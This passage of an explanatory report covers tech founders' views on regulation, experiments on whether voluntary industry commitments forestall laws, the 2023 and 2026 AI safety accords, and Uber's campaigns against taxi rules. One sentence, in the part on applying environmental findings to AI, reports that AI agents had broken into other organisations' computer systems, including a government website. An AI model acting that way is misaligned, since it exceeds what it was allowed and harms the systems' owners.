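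The interaction has a standard error of 0.016, so its true value could plausibly be as high as 0.043. In that case, this kind of self-interest would explain about a third of the gap between founders and other Democrats on technology. The test also can't rule out a broader self-interest, because founders may want light rules for every business, including the banks and insurers that buy their software. The researchers had not planned this analysis and added it after a peer reviewer's comment.

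The same equation shows that the founders' opposition to regulation was mild. Their average score was 0.283 outside technology and 0.348 within it. A score of 0.5 would mean that equal numbers of answers called for more regulation and for less. Founders were more hostile to regulation than other Democrats, but even on drones, self-driving cars and internet data, they chose "increase" more often than "decrease", by about 30 percentage points. Many of their most conservative answers were about employing people.

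Even on unions, self-interest does not fully explain founders' views. Most founders gain little if a teachers' union gets weaker, but 72% of those asked about public-sector unions wanted them to lose influence, close to the 76% who said the same of private-sector unions.

In March 2018 the researchers surveyed undergraduates at Stanford University, which produces more technology founders than any other US university. Among computer science students, 57% wanted redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. The computer science students also agreed with founders about Uber and the florists. Few of them could have learned these views by running a company. They may have been thinking about their future careers, but students who expected to get rich and cared only about money would not have supported taxing the rich. Their courses and friends may also have influenced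 them, and the survey can't separate that influence from the values they brought to Stanford.

On labour unions, by contrast, the computer science students answered like other Democrats. So founders may become hostile to unions once they have employees, or the few students who go on to found companies may already differ from their classmates.

Broockman told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, that he was sure self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views. The survey evidence suggests that it does not explain all of them. Nearly four in five founders rejected tight regulation in general, so a founder who fights a particular rule may sincerely think it is a bad one, even if it would also cost the company money.

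### Does running a business change the owner's mind?

Founders might oppose regulation because people who already dislike it are more likely to start companies, which researchers call *selection*. Or they might learn to dislike it from dealing with permits, payroll and inspectors. Malhotra, who worked on the founder survey, later found evidence for the second explanation in a different group of business people.

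For *The Politics of Small Business Owners*, Malhotra, Margalit and Shi (2025) surveyed 701 current and former owners in early 2024 and compared them with 1,586 Americans who had never owned a business. They found the owners through the records of the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small firms during the Covid-19 pandemic. Only 0.32% of the owners they invited completed the survey and passed its checks. The sample resembled the programme's borrowers in most recorded respects, and the researchers weighted it to match them more closely. However, weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as anger about politics, that might make an owner more likely to answer a text message from a stranger.

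On a scale from 0 for a strong Democrat to 100 for a strong Republican, business owners with employees scored 17.7 points higher than people who had never owned a business. The gap was 10.2 points after adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics. Owners who worked alone were no more Republican than non-owners. Having employees brings an owner under many more rules, and this seems to explain the gap better than business attracting conservatives, which should have made owners who worked alone lean right too.

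Another possible reason is that owners with employees tend to work in different industries from owners without them. In the survey, 34 of 47 construction owners were Republican or leaned Republican, compared with 5 of 14 owners in photography and video.

Malhotra and colleagues also compared people who had started their business with people who had taken one over, often from family. After adjustments, those who had taken one over scored 10.6 points to the right of non-owners on party, while those who had started one scored only 2.3 points to the right. On voting intentions, the two groups were about equally far to the right. Neither result matches what selection predicts, which is that people who took over a business should lean right less because they made less of a choice to become owners. However, people who inherit a family business may also inherit their parents' politics.

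Current owners leaned right more than former owners, as expected if owning a business moves people to the right and the effect fades after they leave. But the difference was modest. After adjustments, current owners were 9.3 points further towards Trump than non-owners, and former owners were 5.6 points further. People who gave up their businesses may also have been different from the start.

The researchers found a similar pattern among doctors, who have much the same training whether or not they own a practice. In voter records, primary care doctors who practised alone were 5.2 percentage points more likely than other doctors to be registered Republicans, or 2.5 points after adjustments. The gap is small, but it comes from official records, so it does not depend on who answers surveys.

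To test selection more directly, the survey measured three traits that might lead someone to start a business. Owners took more risks and were more individualistic than others, but neither trait predicted party support. Belief in hard work predicted support for Republicans, but owners did not hold it more strongly than others. Stanford GSB's *A Closer Look at Small Business Owners Reveals Their Political Preferences* reports that Malhotra had expected personality to explain the difference. The result is slightly more convincing because he was not looking for it.

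Views on regulation, by contrast, accounted for the whole gap. Employers were no more Republican than non-owners who felt the same way about regulation. The researchers take this as a sign that dealing with regulation moves owners to the right. However, the survey measured everything at the same time, and its index of regulation mixed experiences with opinions. Someone who already hated regulation might have started a construction firm and then described every inspection as a burden. The researchers call the work descriptive and do not claim to have isolated cause and effect.

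Selection and experience can both shape founders' views on regulation. Someone who trusts markets may be more likely to start a company, and may come to dislike employment law after having to comply with it. The Stanford results fit this account, because students already shared the founders' views on prices but not on unions.

The mix of people who become founders may also vary over time. *Partisan Entrepreneurship*, a study of 40 million Americans with known party affiliations, found that 6% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats became entrepreneurs between 2005 and 2017. Republicans started relatively more firms under Republican presidents and relatively fewer under Democratic ones. A survey of founders might therefore record a political shift after an election even if no founder had changed their mind. Technology is clearly unusual, though, since Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more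 than four to one in the 2017 sample.

*Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* (Kovács and Sels, 2025) matched 2,292 US founders to voter records and found that people from the same party started companies together more often than chance would predict, even after accounting for age, gender, location and industry. Politically mixed teams were also more likely to shut down. Founders may therefore hear little disagreement from their co-founders about government.

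If experience matters most in shaping founders' views of regulation, their opposition should harden as growth brings more employees and more rules, and simpler paperwork might soften it. If selection matters most, founders should hold the same views before their first hire and after selling the company. The best test would follow the same people from before they founded a company until after they left it, which neither the founder survey nor the small-business survey did.

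### What has changed since 2017

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 survey with a comparable sample of American founders. Malhotra looked back on it in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) and suggested that technology elites were moving right on newer issues, such as Covid restrictions and free speech, though he said he had no survey evidence for this.

Donations by the very rich shifted toward Republicans between 2020 and 2024. The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) reports that billionaires who made their money in technology or finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020. In 2024, dozens of them gave about $509 million more to Republicans, and Elon Musk gave another $294 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans. Fortune (2026) describes the same tilt among billionaires in the 2026 election cycle, with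 exceptions such as LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

These totals count dollars, so they are weak evidence of how many founders changed sides. Suppose 700 of 1,000 founders each give $1,000 to Democrats, 299 give nothing, and one gives $10 million to Republicans. Republicans then receive more than 93% of the money, although 700 of the 701 donors give to Democrats. The Post's figures also combine technology with finance, and include investors and heirs as well as founders.

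Other evidence from 2024 covers more people, but they aren't founders either. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reports that Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68% to 28% for Kamala Harris. The county had swung 8 points towards Trump, the same as California as a whole, so technology workers did not obviously move more than anyone else. VCs for Kamala (2024) surveyed the more than 800 venture capitalists who had signed a pledge to support Harris, but a survey of people who have already endorsed a candidate can't show how investors in general voted, let alone founders.

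Germany, unlike the United States, has a repeated survey of founders' political preferences. Startup-Verband's *Deutscher Startup Monitor 2024 Politische Sonntagsfrage* (2024) gives the party preferences of founders and managing directors for every year from 2018, and 1,828 people took part in 2024. In 2018 the pro-market Free Democrats led with 37.6%, and the Greens had 22.4%. Support for the Greens was 43.6% in 2019 and 50.8% in 2022. In 2024 the Greens led with 41.3%, while the centre-right CDU/CSU had 15.8%, up 4 points from the year before.

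German founders' basic values probably didn't change that much in a year, so party preference is a poor measure of predispositions. American founders could likewise have moved towards Republicans since 2017 without changing their views on regulation much. If they already agreed with Republican donors about regulation, a Democratic administration that regulated technology more aggressively might have been enough to change their vote. The Post offers this as one reason for the billionaires' move. In his 2020 interview with Gelfand, Malhotra expected technology elites to stay in the Democratic Party and push it to the right on regulation. By 2023 he thought they no longer fitted well in either party.

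### Why founders of AI companies may be different

There appears to be no published survey of what AI founders as a group think about regulation. One of the closest substitutes is a 2025 survey of 152 technology startups by Bitkom, a German digital industry association. Of these startups, 63% saw excessive regulation as a reason why products like ChatGPT were not being developed in the European Union, and 45% expected the EU's AI Act to restrict them. The sample was not representative, and probably few if any of the startups were training the most capable models.

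Opinions also depend on whom a rule would affect. *Majority of tech employees and potential founders* (Shen, 2020) reports a poll of 1,275 technology workers and university students in which 81% wanted more regulation of big technology companies. The venture capital firm Index Ventures commissioned the poll partly to learn about people who might start companies. Someone planning a startup could favour such rules on principle, or because the rules would hold back Google and Amazon. The founders of a frontier AI company, which trains the most capable general-purpose models, are now more likely to be subject to such rules themselves.

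The 2017 sample is a poor guide to these founders. It came from a list made in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Its typical company had about 100 employees, while Anthropic spends billions of dollars a year on computing alone. The questions covered gig workers, unions, drones and surge pricing, but not whether a government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. A founder could easily want both weaker employment law and stricter safety testing.

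An average is also a weak basis for predicting what a few people think. In the 2017 survey, about 21% of founders favoured tight regulation. If Anthropic's seven founders were a random draw from that population, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of them favoured it. They are not a random draw, though, because people who start a company with a declared public mission may differ from other founders, and people who start one together tend to think alike.

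Survey respondents also face different incentives from the heads of frontier AI companies. Broockman and colleagues point out that even a rational person with a lot at stake may act on principle when their own choice is unlikely to affect the outcome. The founder of a 100-person company filling in a questionnaire is largely in that position. But when the head of a frontier AI company tells a Senate committee what to put in a bill, the committee may listen, and the answer could cost the company billions of dollars.

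## Experiments on whether voluntary commitments weaken demand for laws

Besides testifying or endorsing a bill, a founder can influence the law by voluntarily restricting what the company does. The vaping company JUUL restricted shop sales of its sweet and fruity flavours, which appeal to teenagers, although no law required it to. Malhotra (2019), the political economist who worked on the founder survey, thinks JUUL was trying to prevent stricter regulation, such as a ban on all flavours, including mint and menthol.

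A *voluntary commitment* is a restraint that a company adopts without being legally required to. It may *forestall* a law if voters and officials believe the company is already dealing with the problem. Companies also make these commitments to please customers and employees, and some founders presumably make them because they think it is right.

### Why a company might act before the law does

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a contest between a firm, an activist and a regulator. The firm can regulate itself at any time, the activist can organise a boycott, and the regulator can impose a rule. Self-regulation saves the government the cost of making and enforcing the rule, but it causes delay because the regulator has a reason to wait to see whether the firm acts first.

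A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the delay arises. Suppose a company's product does $1 million of harm a month. A law to stop the harm would cost the government $10 million, but the company could stop it at no cost to the government. If the regulator waits a month, the public suffers $1 million of harm, but the government saves $10 million if the company gives in. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the company gives in that month is above 10%.

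The company earns an extra $1 million for each month it holds out, and a law would cost it $19 million more than voluntary restraint. It gains by holding out another month if the chance that the regulator acts first is below 5%.

If the chances settle at exactly 10% and 5%, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. The harm then lasts about six and a half months on average. The government has roughly a two-in-three chance of never needing the law. This saves it about $6.5 million on average, but the delay causes $6.5 million of harm, which cancels the saving. If the company could not regulate itself, the regulator would have passed the law at once. The option of self-regulation therefore benefits the company and leaves an activist who cares only about the harm worse off.

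The result reverses when no regulator is active. Without pressure, the company would then carry on indefinitely, so it restrains itself only to prevent or end a boycott. This self-restraint benefits activists at the company's expense. Egorov and Harstad note that their predictions fit the broad pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe, although the two differ in many other ways that could explain it.

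How much an AI company's promise is worth to its critics therefore depends on what the government would have done without it. The promise may be the most they can get if the legislature is deadlocked, but it may keep a bill they support from passing if that bill was close to becoming law.

### Experiments on environmental programmes

Legislators also respond to voters and campaigners, so a voluntary commitment could forestall a law by changing what those groups want. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this on three groups that often demand environmental laws: voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped recruit the activists. "Preempt" in the title means forestall, not federal law overriding state law.

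The experiments covered six environmental issues. On food packaging, for example, participants first said how much they supported a government ban on plastic. They then read about a voluntary programme by the companies and answered the question again. The researchers varied how *deep* the programme was (containers were made of either 30% or 70% recycled material) and how *broad* it was (either half or all of the companies took part).

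Support for the stricter law fell among activists, the public and officials when all the companies joined, but usually not when only half did. Only the activists responded more to deep programmes than to shallow ones.

The researchers also ran simulations to estimate how often supporters of regulation would prevail.

| Voluntary programme | How often supporters of regulation prevailed |
|---|---|
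| None | 68% |
| Half of the companies, shallow or deep | Slightly less than 68% |
| All of the companies, shallow | 16% |
| All of the companies, deep | 4% |

People's reactions had little to do with how much plastic a programme would save. Suppose all the companies are the same size and start with no recycled material. If half of them switch to 70% recycled material, the industry average rises to 35%, whereas if all of them switch to 30%, it rises only to 30%. The first programme would do slightly more for the environment, but the second weakened support for a ban far more.

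Malhotra suggests that people see a programme as a real substitute for regulation only when the whole industry takes part. This is at least partly rational, because one of the main reasons to pass a law is to bind companies that would not restrain themselves, and there seem to be no such companies if every company has joined.

An industry that wanted to avoid regulation would therefore benefit from recruiting every company, even if it had to weaken the promise to do so. If a strict law would cost an industry $500 million, and we treat the simulated percentages as the chance that the law passes, a broad, shallow programme cuts the expected cost by $260 million. Making the programme deep cuts it by only another $60 million, so an industry that cares only about profit will not make the deeper reforms if they cost more than that.

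The percentages do not measure a law's real chance of passage, however, which also depends on committees, lobbyists and a crowded legislative calendar. Participants answered the same question twice with new information in between, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to change their minds. They also read about programmes with a stated number of members and a stated target, whereas real voters rarely know how many companies have joined or whether those companies are meeting their commitments.

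Even so, the study is useful because it isolates one way companies might influence the law. Case studies of lobbying can seldom do this, since a company that makes a public promise is usually also lobbying, donating and advertising. The study also includes officials and activists, who have more influence over a bill than the average voter.

### When a commitment raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, considered two ways people might respond when a company announces a voluntary change, such as adopting sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. The announcement might make them think the problem was under control, or it might draw their attention to a problem that needed a law. Two studies gave some support to the second possibility, finding that voluntary changes can increase public support for legislation, but the effects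 depended on people's political orientation.

The results may differ partly because the researchers asked about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practice the companies had already adopted. If large food companies already buy cage-free eggs, a law requiring them looks affordable, and it may seem unfair that other companies can keep buying cheaper ones. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond the voluntary programme. A company's use of 30% recycled plastic, for example, does not show that it could manage with no plastic at all.

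A promise could therefore increase support for a law that makes the promise compulsory and reduce support for a stricter law. Neither set of experiments compared the two kinds of law directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Another possible explanation is that people learn different things from the announcement. Suppose a voter values solving a problem at 10 points and puts a law's drawbacks at 6, so she supports the law. If she hears that companies have solved half the problem, the law is worth only 5 points to her and she turns against it. But if the announcement also convinces her that solving the whole problem is worth 14 points, solving the remaining half is worth 7 and she still supports the law. This increase in perceived importance should be larger for problems that people have hardly thought about. Participants in the packaging experiment had already answered a question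 about banning plastic, so the announcement was less likely to alert them to the issue.

A conservative who distrusts environmental campaigners might take a problem more seriously when a large company acts on it, while someone who was already worried would learn less from the company's action. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use companies' endorsements in public information campaigns, so a founder who makes a voluntary commitment to forestall a law might help the law's supporters instead.

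Some companies may want their voluntary commitments to lead to tougher regulation. Dana and Nadler cite earlier theoretical work in which a firm adopts costly standards to trigger such regulation and raise its rivals' costs. The hypothetical company Birch could do the same by voluntarily paying for safety tests and then pointing out that its nearest rival does not.

### The 2023 White House commitments

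Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The companies said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

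In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point whenever its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

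The companies did worst at showing that they protected their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's permission. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The exceptions were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against spies. Some of the 16 companies also build few models of their own, so the commitment hardly applies to them. Seven of the 30 questions behind the overall score concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights, so a company could raise its score more by writing thorough reports than by guarding its models well.

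High scores do not show that the commitments changed anything either. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety, and they may have been doing much of this work already. Measuring the effect of the commitments would require knowing what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to find this out.

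The 2023 commitments were fairly broad by the standard of the packaging experiment, but so vague that their depth is hard to judge. Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that this combination can be enough to weaken demand for a law. Even with the commitments in place, President Biden signed an executive order later in 2023 that imposed some requirements on AI developers, though a later administration rescinded it. Nobody can tell from this one case whether the order would have been stricter, or whether Congress would have passed a law, if the companies had promised nothing.

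### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). All except Pichai helped found the company they signed for.

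The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then make an independent assessment, and a committee of the company's board should receive the reports. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026) adds that the companies committed to doing all this whether or not it became compulsory.

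Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules amid growing public concern. Several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluation. Signing probably required little new from those companies, so their signatures are weak evidence of a mission under the costly-support test.

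The accord also leaves room for a law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. If the suggested explanation for the conflicting experiments is right, the accord could increase support for compulsory audits and reduce support for stricter measures, such as requiring government approval before a model's release. An AI company that could accept audits but feared having to wait for approval would welcome that outcome.

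InfoCom reports that after the meeting, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, criticised the reliance on self-regulation and asked Congress to require testing, evaluation and incident reports for the most advanced models. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. This shows strong demand for regulation around the time of the accord, but a single poll can't show whether the accord reduced it.

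The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of threats and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

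The missing signatures make the Paris Call look more like the programmes that only half of the companies joined, which usually did not weaken support for a stricter law. But an American voter might remember that Google and Meta signed the White House accord and conclude that every important company had promised something. Someone more worried about Chinese developers would find both agreements incomplete. Participants in the packaging experiment were told what share of the industry had joined, but with AI, people have to decide for themselves which companies count.

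The Paris Call is also an odd way to forestall laws, because it asks governments for new ones. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the declaration stresses the need for legal frameworks that give companies certainty and protect citizens if large-scale damage occurs. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French safety group CeSIA also thinks the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The declaration did not persuade these critics that regulation had become unnecessary, but AI policy specialists are probably harder to reassure than the average voter.

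### How far the environmental results apply to AI

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' voluntary commitments change support for AI laws. The environmental experiments make it reasonable to expect that an industry-wide promise would weaken support for stricter rules among people who heard about and believed it. They do not establish how large that effect would be, so they do not justify assuming that an AI accord could cut the chance of a strict law from 68% to 16%.

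People may find AI promises harder to believe than promises about plastic. A buyer can understand what 30% recycled plastic means, and an inspector can check it. "Robust internal controls" is much vaguer, and few outsiders can tell whether a company has them. Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions.

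Partial success may also reassure people less about safety than about plastic. Replacing 30% of new plastic reduces the harm somewhat, but if a safety programme prevents most accidents and misses a catastrophic one, the public may care little about those it prevented. By the time of the White House accord, AI agents from OpenAI had already broken into other organisations' computer systems, including an Australian government website. Some voters may have taken the companies' promises as confirmation that the danger was real, which would push opinion in the direction Dana and Nadler found.

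A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly tell some people about an agreement that every leading AI company had signed, others about one that half had signed, and a third group nothing. They could ask everyone whether they support two laws, one that made the agreement compulsory and one that went further. If 70% of the uninformed group supported the stricter law, they would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65% in another group. They should also ask again a few weeks later, because an effect that fades within days is unlikely to influence a bill that takes a year to pass.

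Such an experiment would show how voters respond to a voluntary commitment, but not why a founder signed it. Alder, which fears an epidemic, and Cedar, which wants no law, might make the same safety commitment. They would probably respond differently if a legislator proposed making it compulsory, because Alder intends to keep its promise anyway, while Cedar would lose the freedom to change its mind.

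## Case studies of founder-led companies before the AI boom

The hypothetical founders of Alder and Cedar are trying to influence laws that do not exist yet. In the 2010s, some real founders faced existing laws that banned, or appeared to ban, what they wanted to sell. They started selling it anyway and tried to change the law afterwards.

Pollman and Barry (2017) named this strategy *regulatory entrepreneurship*, which means running a business whose plan depends on changing the law. Most corporate lobbying, by contrast, protects a business that is already legal. American carmakers, for example, have long fought fuel-efficiency rules, but they were not founded to repeal them.

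State laws were an obstacle for the electric carmaker Tesla from the start. Many states required carmakers to sell through independent dealers, and Tesla's founders thought dealers would have little reason to promote electric cars. The laws were more than fifty years old, and much larger carmakers had tried several times to weaken them.

The term "regulatory entrepreneurship" applies to a line of business, not necessarily to a whole company. Google's search engine was clearly legal, but the company needed states to change their traffic laws for its self-driving cars. A regulatory entrepreneur can also succeed without a new statute, because a reliable promise not to enforce the old one works just as well.

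### How growth becomes political strength

A regulatory entrepreneur usually enters a market without asking permission. If the technology is new, the company can argue that legislators never meant to ban something that did not yet exist. Pollman and Barry quote the investor Yishan Wong, who thought a start-up's officers risked little by breaking a fairly minor law, since the worst likely result was that lawsuits would close the company. Venture funds routinely take that kind of risk. If a $5 million stake would be worth $200 million after a change in the law and nothing without one, the fund breaks even on average when the chance of a change is 2.5%.

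The company then tries to grow "too big to ban" before officials react. The ride-hailing company Uber cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid its drivers the difference with investors' money. In 2015 the press reported that Uber had lost $470 million on revenue of about $410 million. The home-rental company Airbnb did not expect a profit until 2020.

Suppose a city takes a year to act against a company that starts with 2,000 customers. If its customer base grows by 10% a month, the company has about 6,300 customers when the city acts. If investors pay for discounts that raise growth to 30% a month, it has about 46,600. If one customer in 20 emails the council, the council receives about 2,300 emails instead of about 310.

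Uber used its app to rally customers against regulation. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the company's growth in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" option to the app. Anyone who chose it saw a predicted wait of 25 minutes and a link to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan, at least for a time.

Airbnb relied on its hosts as well as its guests for political support. In 2015 it spent $8.4 million fighting a San Francisco ballot measure that would have tightened limits on short-term rentals. More than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors, and ads featured people who rented out rooms to pay for childcare or support elderly parents. Voters rejected the measure by 10 percentage points.

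Pollman and Barry expect these tactics to work best for a company that can add customers cheaply, contact them often and appeal to people with high incomes as well as people with modest ones. The type of law also matters, because a company can treat fines as a business expense, but its executives will be more careful if they could go to prison. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, and mobile payment companies have been less willing to test those rules.

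City and state laws are easier to change than national ones, partly because a company can start wherever officials are friendliest. Facing politicians instead of judges also helps. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both went bankrupt after losing copyright cases in federal court. Popularity helped them little because, as Kang points out in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), a competitor who can sue has no reason to care what the public thinks.

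Founders' control of the company can also matter. Google's founders held shares with extra votes, which gave them more freedom to spend on self-driving cars before the law allowed their general use. Even so, investors' complaints about the cost of such projects helped push Google into a 2015 reorganisation that separated those projects from its search and advertising business.

### Uber in Miami and Austin

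Uber began as a way to book licensed limousines. When its rivals Lyft and Sidecar started using unlicensed drivers in their own cars, Uber lobbied local governments to prosecute them. Its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a criminal misdemeanour. In 2012 Uber launched a similar service, UberX, and began to argue that taxi laws did not cover it.

Kalanick's position on taxi regulation changed when Uber's interests did. He may well have disliked the rules on principle, which would fit the 2017 survey where almost all founders approved of Uber's surge pricing. But that dislike does not explain why he wanted officials to enforce the rules against Lyft.

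Miami-Dade County in Florida had some of the strictest rules Uber faced. Passengers had to book private cars at least an hour ahead and pay a high minimum fare. Uber launched anyway and grew to more than 10,000 drivers. Uber and Lyft together paid about $4 million in fines there (Hughes, *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*), which is less than $400 for each Uber driver.

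In January 2016 Jean Monestime, a former taxi driver who chaired the county commission, was sponsoring a bill that Uber said would force it to leave. Uber emailed its customers asking them to contact their commissioners, and Monestime's office was soon getting five to ten calls an hour. Within a week he withdrew his bill, and the commission voted 10 to 2 to give preliminary approval to an ordinance that Uber supported. By May the county had legalized ride-hailing and removed many of its rules for taxis.

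Monestime gave way within days, which suggests that the campaign mattered, but it is harder to say which part persuaded him. Dozens of drivers came to the hearing, the chamber of commerce and the mayor backed Uber, and the company was threatening to withdraw. That threat drew on what Hacker and Pierson call structural power.

The same threat failed in Austin, Texas. Three-quarters of the city's residents commuted by car, and relatively few relied on ride-hailing. Uber and Lyft campaigned against the city's rules for drivers but lost a public vote in 2016 by 56% to 44%, and both companies left. Smaller companies that accepted the rules replaced them, and surveys found that most residents had little trouble getting around. The Texas legislature later overrode the city's rules, as Uber and Lyft had wanted.

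### How Uber lost in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, Uber faced a national law and had no state legislature to turn to. Pelzer, Frenken and Boon (2019), in *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy*, reconstructed the dispute from 322 newspaper articles and a dozen interviews, including one with Wilma Mansveld, the secretary of state responsible for taxis. Uber repeatedly failed to give the researchers an interview, so they relied on its public statements for its side.

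Uber entered Amsterdam in late 2012 with UberBlack, an expensive service that used licensed drivers. It broke some minor rules, for example by not printing receipts, but the transport ministry was willing to tolerate it. In July 2014 Uber added UberPop, which let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars. The ministry, the city and the taxi associations immediately said this was illegal, and a court agreed that December.

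The conflict then escalated. Taxi drivers chased and threatened Uber drivers, the ministry prosecuted several UberPop drivers, and officials raided Uber's Amsterdam office in March 2015. Uber paid the drivers' fines but could not spare them a criminal record.

Uber's Dutch director, Niek van Leeuwen, argued that the taxi law was unclear and outdated. Almost nobody outside Uber accepted that it was unclear, but the argument that it was outdated was much more successful. In May 2015 Mansveld announced looser rules under which taxis no longer needed a taximeter or printed receipts, and explained the change largely as a response to new technology.

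However, a taxi still had to be a dedicated vehicle with a blue licence plate and have an on-board computer to record its trips and the driver's hours. These two requirements kept UberPop illegal. They suited the taxi companies, which now had lower costs and remained protected from amateur drivers. The ministry also had a reason to keep the computers, because the government had recently backed them strongly.

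More than 16,000 people signed Uber's petition to change Dutch law, but Pelzer and colleagues found that it had little effect. In Illinois, Uber had once collected 25,000 signatures in an hour. Fewer voters had a reason to care in the Netherlands, where people had no strong habit of taking taxis and about 80% of the taxi industry's revenue came from contracts, such as transport for patients and older people.

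Uber closed UberPop in November 2015. Pelzer and colleagues conclude that the company could not use its popularity with users to change a well-established system of rules, because its strategies did not fit together. For example, it insisted that it was not a taxi company, which probably made it an awkward partner for officials rewriting the taxi law.

Uber's defeat was only partial. By then it had introduced a Dutch version of UberX, which used licensed drivers, complied with the new rules and cost much less than UberBlack. Parliament also voted to let cities set up areas where companies could test services that the taxi law did not allow. One person the researchers interviewed said this would not have happened without Uber. But by February 2019 no city had used the power to try UberPop.

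In 2022 The Guardian and other news organisations published reports based on more than 124,000 internal Uber documents from 2013 to 2017. Mark MacGann, Uber's former chief lobbyist in Europe, had leaked them to The Guardian. According to the newspaper, when masked men attacked Uber drivers in Amsterdam in 2015, managers arranged for the drivers' police reports to reach a national newspaper without revealing Uber's involvement. They planned to keep the violence in the news for a few days and then offer the government a solution.

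Messages like these are better evidence of motive than a press statement, because the senders did not expect the public to read them. Uber said it would not make excuses for its past behaviour. The files still give an incomplete picture, since they cover the people and subjects MacGann dealt with in his job. They show what managers hoped to achieve with the story, but not whether it changed any official's mind.

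### Why some places accepted ride-hailing

Miami and the Netherlands differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered. In *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019) studied 208 US markets between 2011 and 2015. They found that cities were more likely to ban ride-hailing when their politicians faced little competition, for example because they had held office for a long time. A mayor who might lose the next election has more reason than a secure one to worry about angering passengers by siding with the taxi companies.

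Uber does not seem to have avoided cities where it expected a ban, which would have made this comparison misleading. It entered about 90% of the markets within two years, and a regional manager told Paik and colleagues that the company had looked at a city's size and income, not at the political strength of its taxi companies. Long-serving politicians may still differ in other ways, such as having closer ties to local businesses.

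*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) counts 130 local bans on ride-hailing in 64 US cities between 2009 and 2019. Ride-hailing companies responded by asking state legislatures for laws that would override the cities. They mobilised their users and lobbied heavily, and in 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states.

Wen and colleagues compared US states from 2012 to 2019 to separate the effects of mobilising users from those of conventional lobbying. Mobilising users was associated with a higher chance that a state would legalise ride-hailing, but also with stricter rules to protect users. Conventional lobbying did not show this combination. The link with stricter rules appeared only where people could edit the message Uber had prepared for them, which suggests that some passengers asked for things Uber had not intended, such as better safety checks.

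The researchers used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of mobilisation, but some doubt remains because companies chose when to use it. If the result is right, popularity gives a company less control over the law than private lobbying does. Like the founder, passengers want the service to exist, but they also want protection from dangerous drivers. A founder who asks them to write to their legislators may get a law that allows the service and also requires that protection.

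### Whether the lawbreaking was wrong

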